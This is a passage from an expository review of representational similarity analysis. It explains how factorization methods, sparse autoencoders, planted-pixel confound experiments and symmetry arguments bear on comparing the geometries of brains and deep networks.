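Psychologists faced a similar problem with human judgements, which have no units to inspect. In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues published a set of dimensions learned from a task in which people see three objects and choose the one least like the other two. The choice is easy with a dog, a cat and a car, but with an orange, a carrot and a ball, people might choose by colour, shape or edibility. Different trios therefore reveal different features.

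The model gives each object a list of non-negative weights and defines the similarity of two objects as the dot product of their lists. Given three objects, the probability that people keep a particular pair together is e to the power of that pair's similarity, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three pairs. Suppose a dog and a cat both have weights of (2, 0) and a car has (0, 2). The dog-cat similarity is 4 and the others are 0, so the model predicts that people will choose the car as the odd one out e⁴/(e⁴ + 2) of the time, or about 96 per cent. A program adjusts the weights to make the observed choices likely, while a penalty pushes as many weights as possible towards zero.

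Rotating all the lists together would leave every dot product, and so every prediction, unchanged, but the ban on negative weights and the penalty favour one set of axes. Researchers then look at the objects with the largest weights on each dimension and name it, for example "food-related" or "fluffy".

The same approach works for a network, because a researcher can use its responses to compute which of three images is least similar to the other two. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied it to people and a network trained on natural images. They found that a small number of dimensions, some visual and some semantic, could describe the network's representation. Because the approach gives the same kind of dimensions for both systems, a researcher can ask which features they share as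 well as how strongly their matrices correlate.

### Factorizing the matrix directly

Similarity-based representation factorization (SRF), an alternative to MDS with a hold-out test for the number of dimensions, fits non-negative weights to any similarity matrix. It approximates the matrix S by WWᵀ, where W has a row for each image and a column for each of r dimensions, and each entry is the image's weight on that dimension. The program starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the squared error over the pairs whose similarity is known. Mahner and colleagues found that leaving out the missing pairs recovered the dimensions better than estimating their similarities first.

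The program chooses the number of dimensions, r, that best predicts the hidden entries in the hold-out test. Hiding entries at random can fail because the remaining entries may already determine the hidden ones. With one dimension, the similarity of images p and q equals the similarity of p to a third image, k, times the similarity of q to k, divided by k's similarity to itself. With 92 images, one image's similarities to itself and to the other 91 are therefore enough to calculate the similarity of every other pair. In noise-free data, a model with too many dimensions can predict the hidden entries as well as one with the right number, so the test has no clear best r. Mahner and colleagues avoid this by setting aside a large share of the entries before the test begins, leaving too few to determine the rest.

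| Data | Items | Dimensions | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| people's arrangements of 92 pictures | 92 | 2 | 0.67 |
| people's ratings of animals | 120 | 10 | 0.90 |
| people's ratings of varied images | 120 | 6 | 0.86 |
| people's odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 0.61 |
| CLIP, an image-text network | 1,854 | 40 | 0.88 |
| macaque IT recordings | 1,854 | 78 | 0.98 |
| fMRI from one person | 9,841 | 78 | 0.99 |
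| word associations | 8,647 | 268 | not applicable |

The median for the seven densely sampled data sets is 0.88. In the word-association data, only 1.27 per cent of pairs had a positive link, so Mahner and colleagues instead tested how often the model ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one. It did so 95 per cent of the time.

The number of dimensions depends on the set of images and on how much noise the data contain, so it is not a count of the features a system has. A larger set of images can reveal distinctions that a small one can't. The 92 pictures gave only two dimensions, one of which separated animate from inanimate things, but the fit left a third of the variance unexplained.

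Factorizing the matrix first can also help a researcher test a named feature. If four independent features contribute equally to a matrix, a perfect model RDM for one of them correlates at only about 0.5 with the whole matrix, and noise lowers this further. Mahner and colleagues simulated such matrices, factorized them, and compared each true feature with its matching dimension instead of with the whole matrix. SRF detected the features at noise levels where RSA often missed them. Its advantage was larger when they built the matrices from the human odd-one-out dimensions, especially for dimensions with little variance, such as "orange".

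The simulations favored SRF in several ways. They generated the similarities from non-negative features, as SRF assumes, and gave SRF the correct number of dimensions. They also used RSA to test each feature on its own, although a researcher with several hypotheses could fit the model RDMs together. The results are good evidence that separating features before testing them can help, but they don't show how large the benefit would be in a real network, where the features might not be non-negative.

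### When is there only one solution?

For the four toy images, let the similarity of two images be the number of properties they share. An image has a similarity of 2 with itself, 1 with an image of the same shape or colour, and 0 with its opposite, such as red round and green long. Because weights can't be negative, contributions from different dimensions can't cancel, so two images with a similarity of 0 can't both have positive weights on the same dimension. Each dimension can therefore have positive weights for at most two images, and those two must share a property. There are four such pairs, each with a similarity of 1, so each pair needs its own dimension. A solution with four dimensions must then have one each for red, green, round and long. Each image's similarity of 2 with itself then forces all the positive weights to be 1, so the solution is unique apart from the order of the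 columns.

Non-negativity has removed the rotation problem here and made the four-dimensional solution unique, but only because the similarity scale gives some pairs of images a value of zero. Adding 1 to every similarity removes those zeros and leaves the distances unchanged, because the additions cancel out. Three dimensions can then reproduce the new matrix exactly, in infinitely many ways. In one solution, the first dimension has weights of 1.63 for the red round image, 0.82 for the two images that share one property with it, and 0 for the green long one. In another, it has weights of 1.39 for both red images and 0.24 for both green ones. A researcher would probably label the first "red and round" and the second "red", but the distances are the same in both solutions and so can't determine which label is right.

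For a given number of dimensions, the answer is unique if every dimension has at least one image with weight on that dimension alone. Any other solution of the same size must equal WQ for some rotation or reflection Q. In WQ, the rows for these pure images are multiples of the rows of Q, so Q can't contain negative numbers. The rows of Q must also be at right angles to each other, which for non-negative rows means that no two of them have a non-zero entry in the same column. Each row then has only one non-zero entry, so Q only reorders the dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the toy images with zeros show. Natural photographs may often fail it, because few of them show only one feature.

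Mahner and colleagues don't prove that their solutions are unique, but their simulations fit this reasoning. SRF recovered the true dimensions accurately when each image had weight on only a few of them, and less accurately as the dimensions overlapped more. On real data, they ran SRF 30 times from random starting weights, and the dimensions' reliability across runs ranged from 0.82 for the fMRI data to above 0.99 for the three smallest data sets. Dimensions that change from run to run are untrustworthy, and even stable ones may depend on choices that were the same in every run.

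The most important of these choices is how to turn responses into similarities. When a layer's responses include negative values, SRF uses the formula exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the Euclidean distance between two patterns and σ is 0.4 times the median distance. Two images at the median distance then have a similarity of only 0.04. The formula therefore produces many values near zero, which help narrow down the solution but come from the formula, not the network. Mahner and colleagues chose the factor of 0.4 because earlier work found that it made the factorization stable and accurate. For the toy square, the formula gives neighbouring images a similarity of 0.04 and opposite ones 0.002, so a four-dimensional solution would have roughly one dimension for each image instead of one for each property. Four images are too few for a fair test, but the example shows how the choice of formula can affect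 which features are recovered.

Non-negative weights also suit some features better than others. Colour was a single red-green axis in the original toy layer, but the factorization split it in two. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in visual area V4 whose responses change gradually between the kind of image that activates them most and the kind that activates them least. If both ends matter, a non-negative dimension can represent only one of them. The factorization could similarly split a smooth gradient such as size into several overlapping dimensions, because the smallest and largest things would have almost no similarity.

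### Are the labels right?

The factorization produces columns of numbers, which people then name. A dimension with high weights for oranges, carrots and basketballs might be named "orange", "round" or "found in a kitchen or gym". Mahner and colleagues warn that a model with too many dimensions can fit noise with dimensions that still look meaningful. Being able to name a dimension is therefore weak evidence that the system encodes the named feature.

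Predicting new data is a better test. Mahner and colleagues used the dimensions from word associations to predict other people's ratings of the same words on nine scales. Correlations between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness. They also used the dimensions from odd-one-out choices to predict separate similarity ratings of 48 objects, with a correlation of 0.90. The results are strong, but they validate the dimensions as a set. The predicted word ratings came from a regression on all the dimensions together, and the predicted similarities came from dot products over the dimensions, so neither test depends much on whether any one dimension has the right name.

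Two quite different sets of dimensions can predict people's choices about equally well. For the 1,854 objects in the odd-one-out task, the published set trained directly on people's choices has 66 dimensions and predicted 64.12 per cent of new choices correctly. SRF, applied to the table of pairwise similarities, produced 35 dimensions that predicted 63.97 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and people who saw the same trio agreed with one another 67.67 per cent of the time. Because the published set has nearly twice as many dimensions, at least some of the features in the two sets must differ.

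With an artificial network, researchers can test a label more specifically by editing images. If a dimension represents the colour orange, turning a photograph grey should lower the photograph's weight on that dimension, and repainting a blue car orange should raise it. If the dimension represents roundness instead, these edits would barely change the weight. To find the edited photograph's weights, the researcher would compute its similarity to the original images and fit the new weights while keeping W fixed.

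### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers studying artificial networks more often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, which works directly on the response patterns. It is a small second network that describes each pattern as a weighted sum of learned directions in the space of units. The weights, called activations, can't be negative, and training keeps most of them at zero for any one image. As with SRF, the researcher looks at the images with the highest activations for each direction and tries to name what they share.

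The main difference is that each autoencoder feature comes with a direction in the network's activations, which a researcher can remove to test whether the network relies on it. A column of W only gives a weight for each image. To find a matching direction, the researcher would have to fit one to the unit responses, which the similarity matrix doesn't contain.

Autoencoders can also handle far more images, because they process one response pattern at a time rather than comparing every pair of images. The 1,854 objects already have 1,717,731 pairs, and a million images would have about 500 billion. An autoencoder can learn from millions of images and look for thousands of features, including rare ones. SRF has the advantage of needing no response patterns, so it can analyse human judgements, brain recordings and networks in the same way. Mahner and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders as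 a related method but don't test SRF against them, so it is unclear which finds more accurate features when both can be used.

Methods that work from the responses also need assumptions. If all of a layer's response patterns were rotated, an autoencoder could rotate its directions to match and keep exactly the same activations. Like SRF, it therefore doesn't depend on which axes are the network's own units, and relies on sparsity to choose its features.

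Adding a sparsity penalty can produce different features from banning negative weights alone. Suppose an autoencoder with four features learns from the original toy layer, with a penalty on the sum of the activations and every direction scaled to length 1. If its features are red, green, round and long, each image needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. If it has one feature for each combination, such as "red and round", each image needs a single activation of 1.41. Both sets of features reconstruct the layer's activations exactly, but the second has a lower penalty, even though the layer has one unit for shape and one for colour.

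## Can two systems share a geometry while using different features?

The rotated toy layer spread shape and colour over its units differently from the original, but both layers encoded the same two properties. Two systems can also have nearly the same RDM when they encode no properties in common. Fodor and Lepore had argued that such pairs were conceivable. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) tested whether they can arise with real networks, photographs and brain recordings by building pairs and measuring how closely their geometries could match.

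### Balloons, light bulbs and dogs

Imagine that one system encodes only how an object's surface reflects light and another encodes only its overall shape. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the two systems would have similar geometries if objects with similar surfaces also had similar shapes, as balloons and light bulbs do, and objects with different surfaces had different shapes, as dogs and light bulbs do. Suppose a balloon, a bulb and a dog score 9, 8 and 1 for gloss and 9, 7 and 2 for roundness, on a scale from 0 to 10. The distances for balloon and bulb, balloon and dog, and bulb and dog are then 1, 8 and 7 in the first system and 2, 7 and 5 in the second, which gives a correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of distances.

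Gloss and shape are second-order confounds in this set. An ordinary confound is a feature that occurs with a category, such as a road behind every car. With a second-order confound, the distances must also match, so that objects far apart in one feature are far apart in the other. Because the confound is in the pictures, cleaner recordings and cross-validated distances would only give a more accurate estimate of the 0.96.

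Replacing the dog with a woollen pompom (gloss 1, roundness 9) changes the correlation to −0.61, even though neither system has changed. The example shows two effects named by Dujmović and colleagues. In the mimic effect, two systems that process images very differently have similar geometries because of confounds in the images. In the modulation effect, the RSA score for the same two systems rises or falls with the choice of test images.

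### Two formulas that agree on some inputs

In the first of their four studies, Dujmović and colleagues used pairs of numbers as inputs instead of photographs, and no neural networks. Each pair stood for an object's position in a space of two stimulus features. Two systems transformed these inputs, and the researchers compared the dot products of the transformed patterns. They computed these with kernels, formulas that give the dot product of two transformed inputs directly from the inputs themselves. For inputs x and y, the radial-basis kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It depends only on the distance between the inputs. The cosine kernel, x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖), depends only on the angle between them, measured from the origin.

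One set of 100 inputs represented birds and bicycles as two clusters, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). Another set represented dogs and aeroplanes as clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres are 9.9 apart in both sets, so the radial-basis kernel gives both pairs of centres the same low similarity. The cosine between the centres is 0.25 in the first set but 1 in the second, because (1, 1) and (8, 8) lie in the same direction from the origin. The radial-basis and cosine similarity matrices therefore correlated strongly for birds and bicycles but weakly for dogs and aeroplanes.

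Both systems received the same two numbers, so this study is better evidence about systems that transform the same inputs differently than about systems that use different features. In the later studies, the features themselves differ.

### One pixel for each category

The second study used VGG-16 and the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Dujmović and colleagues trained one copy of the network normally and computed the distances between categories in its last convolutional layer. They then searched for ten positions in the image, one for each category, whose pairwise distances correlated at over 0.9 with the category distances. If the network's patterns for cats and dogs were close together, the cat position would tend to be near the dog position. They added a single pixel to every image at its category's position and trained another copy of the network on the altered images.

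This second copy learned to rely on the pixel. It classified test pictures perfectly when they contained the pixel and performed near chance when they did not, while the normal copy did equally well with or without it. Yet when the test pictures contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two copies was close to the noise ceiling and comparable to the score between two normally trained networks.

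The high score might have arisen because both copies had learned the same features in their convolutional layers and differed only in the final classifier. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues trained more copies with pixel positions that were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the normal network's category distances. These copies also relied entirely on the pixel, but their scores were much lower. If shared features had produced the high score, the pixel positions should not have mattered. All the pixel-trained copies also scored low on pictures without the pixel.

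The choice of test pictures probably made the match easier. Pictures within a CIFAR-10 category can evoke very different patterns, so Dujmović and colleagues used the five from each category that best matched its average pattern. Only 100 of the resulting 1,225 pairs of pictures are within a category. Mehrer and colleagues found that distances within categories tend to differ even between normally trained copies of a network. The result therefore shows that a pixel can approximate the distances between categories, but it provides little evidence about the finer arrangement within them.

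### A white patch and monkey cortex

The third study replaced the normal network with inferior temporal cortex. Dujmović and colleagues used existing recordings from two macaques and the 3,200 pictures the animals had seen. The pictures showed eight kinds of object in random poses on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers computed the distances between the eight categories in the monkeys' responses, then chose a position for each category so that the distances between positions matched. They added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each picture at its category's position. They used a patch because a single pixel was too hard for a network to learn from so few pictures.

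The patch networks were trained from scratch, so no features learned from ImageNet could explain a match with the brain. When the patch positions followed the monkeys' category distances, these networks matched IT as well as networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the unaltered pictures. With the other positions, or without the patch, they scored significantly lower. The main scores came from only 28 distances between categories, but comparing all 3,200 pictures individually gave qualitatively similar results.

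However, the monkeys never saw the patches. The high score comes from comparing a network's responses to altered images with a monkey's responses to the originals, whereas RSA normally requires both systems to see the same images. When the patch networks processed the originals, they scored low. The experiment assumes that a monkey's responses would have been much the same with the patch present, which is plausible for such a small patch but untested.

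### Positions taken from the category tree

The fourth study placed the pixels without using any brain data, because natural confounds don't come from a search for positions that match a brain's geometry. It used 910 pictures in six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects, and artificial objects. The researchers trained networks on 818 pictures and tested them on the other 92, which earlier work had used to find a common geometry in monkeys and people.

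Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand to follow the category tree. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate things were near the top of the frame and those for animate things were near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right. Averaged over five such arrangements, the networks' RSA score with human IT fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval for normally trained networks. With randomly placed pixels, the score was significantly lower. As before, the pixel networks classified images almost perfectly with the pixel and failed without it.

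This is the most relevant of the four studies to published work, because many natural features follow the same tree. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in shape, and probably in colour and texture too. A network that relied on any one of these features could match the broad divisions in IT.

A pixel network cannot use the pixel to tell two human faces apart, because it is in the same place in both. Comparing only pictures within a category should therefore show that the network relies on the pixel. On these 92 pictures, however, the monkey and human geometries barely agreed within either kind of face, so there would be little shared structure to compare the network against. A larger set with more varied pictures in each category would be a better test.

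### What does a planted confound prove about natural images?

A single counterexample proves that a high RSA score does not guarantee shared features, but it can't show how often the inference fails. Dujmović and colleagues write that the error is "not just possible but also probable", but they acknowledge that their results can't establish whether such confounds exist in current image sets or explain published scores. The more cautious statement is better supported, because the planted pixel identified its category perfectly and was easy for a network to learn, which is rarely true of a single natural feature.

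A high score is weaker evidence of shared features if different features could also produce it. Suppose a network that shares IT's features would reach a certain score 90 per cent of the time, and a network using other features that follow the same category tree would reach it 60 per cent of the time. Observing that score would multiply the odds of shared features by only 1.5. The real probabilities are unknown and depend on the images.

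Texture is the best-known candidate for a natural confound. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers et al., 2023) describes experiments with pictures that combine the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant. People call the animal a cat, while networks often call it an elephant. Because shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, a network's texture features could produce a geometry similar to that of the brain's shape features.

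That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zeman and colleagues found that networks also encode shape, so a match with the brain might come from shape features even if the networks classify mostly by texture. Kalfas and colleagues used abstract silhouettes with no surface texture, and trained networks still matched the neural data almost as well as the data allowed. Some other property of the outlines could still be a confound.

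Some evidence points to a problem in unaltered pictures, though it comes from a different measure. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used the monkey recordings from the third study to examine neural predictivity, the accuracy with which a fitted linear mapping from a network's units predicts the recorded responses. They found that a good proportion of it came from the backgrounds rather than the objects. The backgrounds were random, so they couldn't have helped anyone recognise the objects. The monkeys' neurons and the networks may really have shared responses to the backgrounds, but that is not evidence that they recognise objects in the same way.

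Replacing RSA with neural predictivity therefore doesn't remove the problem. Bowers and colleagues also cite work, unpublished at the time, in which networks trained on the patches predicted monkey responses much better when the test pictures contained the patches. The patches' positions made no difference, probably because a fitted mapping doesn't have to preserve distances.

### Replies from the method's defenders

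One reply is that RSA's proponents never claimed it identifies features. Schütt and colleagues describe the distance matrix as a summary of the information available in any linear projection of the responses, if the noise is equal in all directions. This is correct for the images in the experiment. A readout from the gloss system could separate the round balloon and bulb from the dog, but it would fail on the pompom. Dujmović and colleagues agree that ignoring how information is distributed over units can be useful, but they object that the geometry also omits which property of the image the information is about.

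Another reply follows from the holistic view of content, which holds that the geometry is the representation, so two systems with the same distances represent the images alike by definition. In an earlier version of *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (2022), Dujmović and colleagues accepted that their results were no problem for someone who holds this view. In the later version, they add that such a person should still care about the modulation effect, since the same two systems would represent the world alike according to one set of pictures and differently according to another. Someone who holds the holistic view also has no reason to ask whether the brain recognises a light bulb by its shape or its gloss, which is the kind of question vision researchers usually want to answer.

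Dujmović and colleagues still recommend RSA for testing model RDMs that each express a definite hypothesis, such as that differences in brightness drive the responses. A confound can make the wrong hypothesis fit, but the researcher at least knows what the model RDM encodes. In a comparison between a brain and a deep network, the features on both sides are unknown.

The wider criticism by Bowers and colleagues drew published commentaries, mostly about how to evaluate networks as models of vision, not about second-order confounds. Bowers and colleagues criticise ranking networks by how well they predict brain activity or behaviour across a whole image set. They argue that psychologists should instead change one property of the images at a time and see whether a model responds as people do. *Let's move forward* (DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, 2023) objects that Bowers and colleagues offer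 no alternative models, avoid public benchmarks, and want a separate model for each phenomenon. It also describes plans to add new comparisons between models and humans to Brain-Score, a public benchmark that rates networks on many data sets.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an alternative. DiCarlo and colleagues consider it essential that a model can take an image as input. Bowers and colleagues had already objected that this requirement excludes older theories, such as one in which people recognise objects from an arrangement of simple parts. That theory can't process a photograph, but it predicts the results of many experiments. The lack of an alternative that can process photographs may be a good reason to keep using networks, but it doesn't make a high score better evidence about their features.

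More comparisons would help if Brain-Score reported their results separately. One of its behavioural studies presented objects as both photographs and line drawings, which could reveal how much a network depends on shape. Bowers and colleagues complain that the benchmark averages over all conditions, so the score doesn't show the effect of each manipulation.

In a less confrontational commentary, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) see deep networks as a general framework for psychology that can capture human cognition broadly as well as individual phenomena. Their earlier work shows how the two approaches can be combined. They helped design the 54 photographs that vary shape and category separately, which Zeman and colleagues later analysed with RSA.

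### Which distance describes the mechanism?

Even with perfectly controlled images, a researcher has to choose how to measure distance. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that this choice prevents RSA from showing that a network and a brain use the same mechanism. Researchers use RSA as evidence that a network's parts map onto the brain's, which is the usual requirement for a mechanistic explanation. But correlation distance and Euclidean distance pick out different types of mechanism, and researchers have no established way to decide which matters for recognising objects.

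Correlation distance ignores a pattern's overall strength, so it fits a mechanism in which only the relative activity of the units carries information. If overall strength also matters, Euclidean distance fits because it is sensitive to both. The choice of distance can have large effects, as it did on the agreement between the network copies that Mehrer and colleagues trained.

Grujičić concludes that RSA does not establish whether a network's mechanism is the one the brain uses. Grujičić also argues that because researchers build these networks with little theory about the brain, the solutions found in training are too unconstrained to count even as accounts of how the brain might *possibly* recognise objects. This second argument conflicts with Kieval's view that a network's simplifications can bring out causal patterns it shares with a brain.

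The argument about distances is strong against conclusions drawn from a single measure, but it does not show that the choice of measure must remain arbitrary. In an artificial network, an experimenter could test whether the strength of a layer's pattern matters to later layers by doubling it and seeing whether the classification changes. This test is much harder in a brain. The argument is also weaker against researchers who use networks as a source of hypotheses to test in the brain rather than as an explanation of it.

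### Images that separate the features

The most direct remedy for a confound is to vary the features independently. For gloss and shape, that means including both round and long objects, each in glossy and matt versions. The team's later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), argues that RSA needs such manipulated images to serve as a tool for comparing networks with people.

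One picture of each kind is not enough to make the gloss and shape RDMs uncorrelated. No two of the four pictures match in both features, so a pair that matches in gloss must differ in shape. If each distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a difference, the two RDMs correlate at −0.5. With m pictures of each kind, the correlation is −1/(4m − 2), which is about −0.03 for ten pictures of each. Researchers should therefore check the correlation between the model RDMs, not just count how many pictures have each feature.

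This approach works only for features the experimenter has thought of. Crossing ten features with two values each would take 1,024 kinds of picture, and many combinations don't exist in nature. Dujmović and colleagues make a similar point about statistical corrections, which can remove the influence of a confound only if it is known. In natural photographs, the confound is usually unknown and may be present throughout the collection.

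Factorizing the similarity matrix doesn't solve this problem either. Mahner and colleagues developed their shared dimensions for people and networks because a similarity score measures the degree of alignment without identifying the factors behind it. But a network that relied on the pixel would probably produce a dimension on which all the human faces had high weights, and a researcher looking at those pictures would naturally name it "faces". Moving or deleting the pixel would reveal the mistake.

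Another remedy is to choose images for which the candidate models predict different responses. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced these "controversial stimuli" in 2020. Kriegeskorte also helped originate RSA, and critics of RSA now recommend this test. For example, the gloss system places the pompom far from the balloon, while the shape system places them in the same spot, so a brain region's response to the pompom is evidence for one system or the other. Such images would be especially useful for comparing networks like the nine that Storrs and colleagues tested, which fit human IT about equally well on ordinary photographs. The test can only choose between the candidates, though, so if the region actually encodes a third property that also separates the pompom from the balloon, the results will wrongly favor the gloss system.

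Testing on new images helps only if they break the confound. In the second study, the test pictures were new to the networks, but the confounding pixels were in the same positions as in training, and the score stayed close to the ceiling. Removing those pixels revealed the difference. Holding out part of a photograph collection is therefore a weak check, because both parts probably contain the same natural confounds. Switching to silhouettes or line drawings is a stronger check.

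*The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity* proposes that two systems with similar representations should score highly on any set of images. This is a demanding standard, and a single low score can have other causes. The images may be so alike that noise dominates the distances between them, or the systems may encode the same features in different proportions. The paper also proposes using RSA to reject models rather than to select them. That is safer than treating the top score as proof that a model is right, but networks that do the same thing can have different geometries, so a poor match doesn't always mean a model has the wrong features.

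A statistical alternative is to remove the similarity that both systems inherit from the images. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui and colleagues, 2022) reports that even random networks can have similar geometries, because similar input images tend to evoke similar responses. Its method fits each layer's similarities as a multiple of the input similarities, subtracts that multiple, and compares the remainders.

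Suppose three pairs of images have input similarities of 1, 2 and 2. One layer gives these pairs similarities of 4, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 5 and 3. The cosine between the two layers' lists is 0.89. For both layers, the best-fitting multiple of the input similarities is 2, 4 and 4. Subtracting it leaves 2, −1 and 0 for the first layer and 0, 1 and −1 for the second. The cosine between these remainders is −0.32, so the apparent agreement between the layers came from the inputs.

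This correction depends on how the researcher measures input similarity. The planted pixel would barely affect a pixel-by-pixel measure, since it is one of 50,176 in a 224 by 224 picture, so the correction would probably leave the mimic effect in the second study almost unchanged. The correction can also remove real agreement between systems. If both encode an object's size, and size strongly affects the pixels, subtracting the input similarities will hide some of what the systems have in common.

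## Can networks that do the same thing have different geometries?

The planted pixel gave two networks similar geometries even though they relied on different features. Conversely, two networks can encode the same feature and perform equally well but have very different RDMs. Mehrer and colleagues' ten networks may be an example, but their RDMs couldn't show whether the networks had learned different features. In smaller networks, researchers can work out exactly what differs.

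### Four units around a circle

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth start with four units that encode a position on a circle, such as an arrow's direction. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each unit's response is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative, so each unit responds to half of the circle. The first unit's preferred direction, φ, is arbitrary, and it determines the other three. The table gives the response patterns for four arrows at two values of φ.

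| Arrow's direction | φ = 0° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

For any φ between 0 and 90 degrees, arrows 90 degrees apart have a dot product of sin φ cos φ, and opposite arrows have a dot product of 0. When φ is 0 degrees, every pair has a squared distance of 2, so the patterns form a tetrahedron, the shape that a flat map cannot reproduce. When φ is 45 degrees, the squared distance is 1 between neighbouring arrows and 2 between opposite arrows, so the patterns form a flat square. Linear CKA between the two versions is 0.82. The Pearson correlation between their RDMs is undefined because all six distances in the tetrahedron are equal.

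A linear readout can recover the arrow's direction perfectly from either version. At φ = 0°, the first unit's response minus the third's gives the arrow's horizontal coordinate, and the second's minus the fourth's gives its vertical coordinate. At φ = 45°, the same two subtractions give coordinates along tilted axes, and different output weights convert these to horizontal and vertical coordinates. This works for every direction on the circle, not just the four in the table.

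The distances change because of the shape of the curve on which the response patterns lie. This closed curve consists of four quarter-circle arcs, each in the plane of two neighbouring units, with a bend where one arc meets the next. Changing φ moves all the patterns along the curve by the same amount. The distance between two patterns along the curve stays the same, but the straight-line distance depends on where they are relative to the bends. At φ = 0°, the four patterns are at the bends, and at φ = 45°, they are halfway between them.

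The RDM still describes the four arrows correctly. With evenly spread noise, a readout could tell 0° from 90° more reliably at φ = 0° than at φ = 45°, but it could tell 45° from 135° more reliably at φ = 45°. These advantages balance out over the whole circle. It would be a mistake to infer from these four images that one network encodes direction better, or that the two encode different features.

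### When does a symmetry change the matrix?

If all directions are equally common, turning every arrow by the same angle is a symmetry, because the set of images stays the same. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that shifting a network's tuning by such a symmetry doesn't affect how well the best readout can perform any task that respects it. A task respects the symmetry if turning the arrow either turns the correct answer by the same angle or leaves it unchanged, and if errors count equally in every direction. The result also holds for noisy units, provided the noise depends on the image only through the units' average responses. A standard model of neurons, in which the noise grows with the firing rate, meets this condition.

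The similarity matrix is less stable. Let h(x) be the response pattern for image x, and let x′ be the same image turned by the symmetry. The matrix for all possible images stays the same if and only if a single rotation or reflection O of the response space satisfies h(x′) = O h(x) for every image, because no other kind of change preserves every dot product. Some networks are built to meet this condition, but the four rectified units don't meet it, because no rotation or reflection turns a tetrahedron into a flat square.

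The difference in geometry may not show up with a small image set. If the images are only arrows at 0 and 180 degrees, the squared distance between their representations is 2 at every φ.

The correction by Cui and colleagues, which subtracts the similarity that a layer inherits from its input images, doesn't remove the differences either. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that for the full set of images it subtracts the same amount at every φ. An experimenter who knows the symmetry could average the dot products for all pairs of arrows 90 degrees apart, which gives about 0.32 at every φ. With natural photographs, though, researchers often don't know which symmetries to average over.

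### A thousand networks and one rotated character

To test whether this happens in networks that learn from images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth made 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character, covering the full circle. They trained 1,000 autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input), each from different random starting weights. Each network had 32 hidden units, and training penalized their activity. The units that stayed active became tuned to limited ranges of rotation that together roughly covered the circle. The researchers estimated each network's offset from the positions of its units' tuning curves.

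Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity of two images 25 degrees apart increased with the size of the offset (r = 0.76). The error in reproducing the images was almost uncorrelated with offset size (r = 0.03). CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew (r = −0.91), though this correlation measures how consistently CKA fell but not by how much. Because the networks had the same task and the same images, the fall in CKA is strong evidence that an arbitrary feature of the solution can affect a similarity score.

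The effect shrinks when many broadly tuned units cover the circle. If the number of units n is a multiple of four and each responds to half the circle, the normalised similarity of two arrows 90 degrees apart can vary with φ by at most (2/n) tan(π/n). This limit is 0.5 for four units, about 0.10 for eight and about 0.02 for 16. Narrower tuning makes the effect larger because fewer units respond to each image.

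Training can also reduce the number of distinct units in a layer. In simulations with 15 hidden units, noisy training aligned all of them along four directions, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four units. As the noisy training continued, the offset drifted, so a single network's similarity matrix changed.

It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary vision networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth started the sequence of rotated images at different angles in three pretrained models (ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2), compared the resulting matrices, and found that CKA varied systematically with the starting angle. They present this only as proof that such dependence can exist in pretrained models. The result doesn't show that the dependence is common or large, or that the different arrangements are equally useful. Object recognition probably doesn't treat all rotations alike,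 since photographs contain far more upright cars than upside-down ones. Arbitrary offsets may explain some of the disagreement between Mehrer and colleagues' networks, but nobody has tested this.

### Stretching a layer

Networks that do the same thing can also have different geometries without any symmetry in the images. Suppose one hidden unit encodes shape and another encodes colour, as in the earlier toy layer. Doubling the shape unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but quadruples the squared distance between images that differ only in shape, from 4 to 16. The distance for colour stays at 4. The rescaling also works if the unit is a ReLU, because doubling its input doubles its output.

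In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe work out how much a network's hidden geometry can vary while its output stays the same. They study linear networks with one hidden layer, whose output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same output. Q can stretch the hidden patterns as well as rotate them. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ cancels it out or gives it zero weight.

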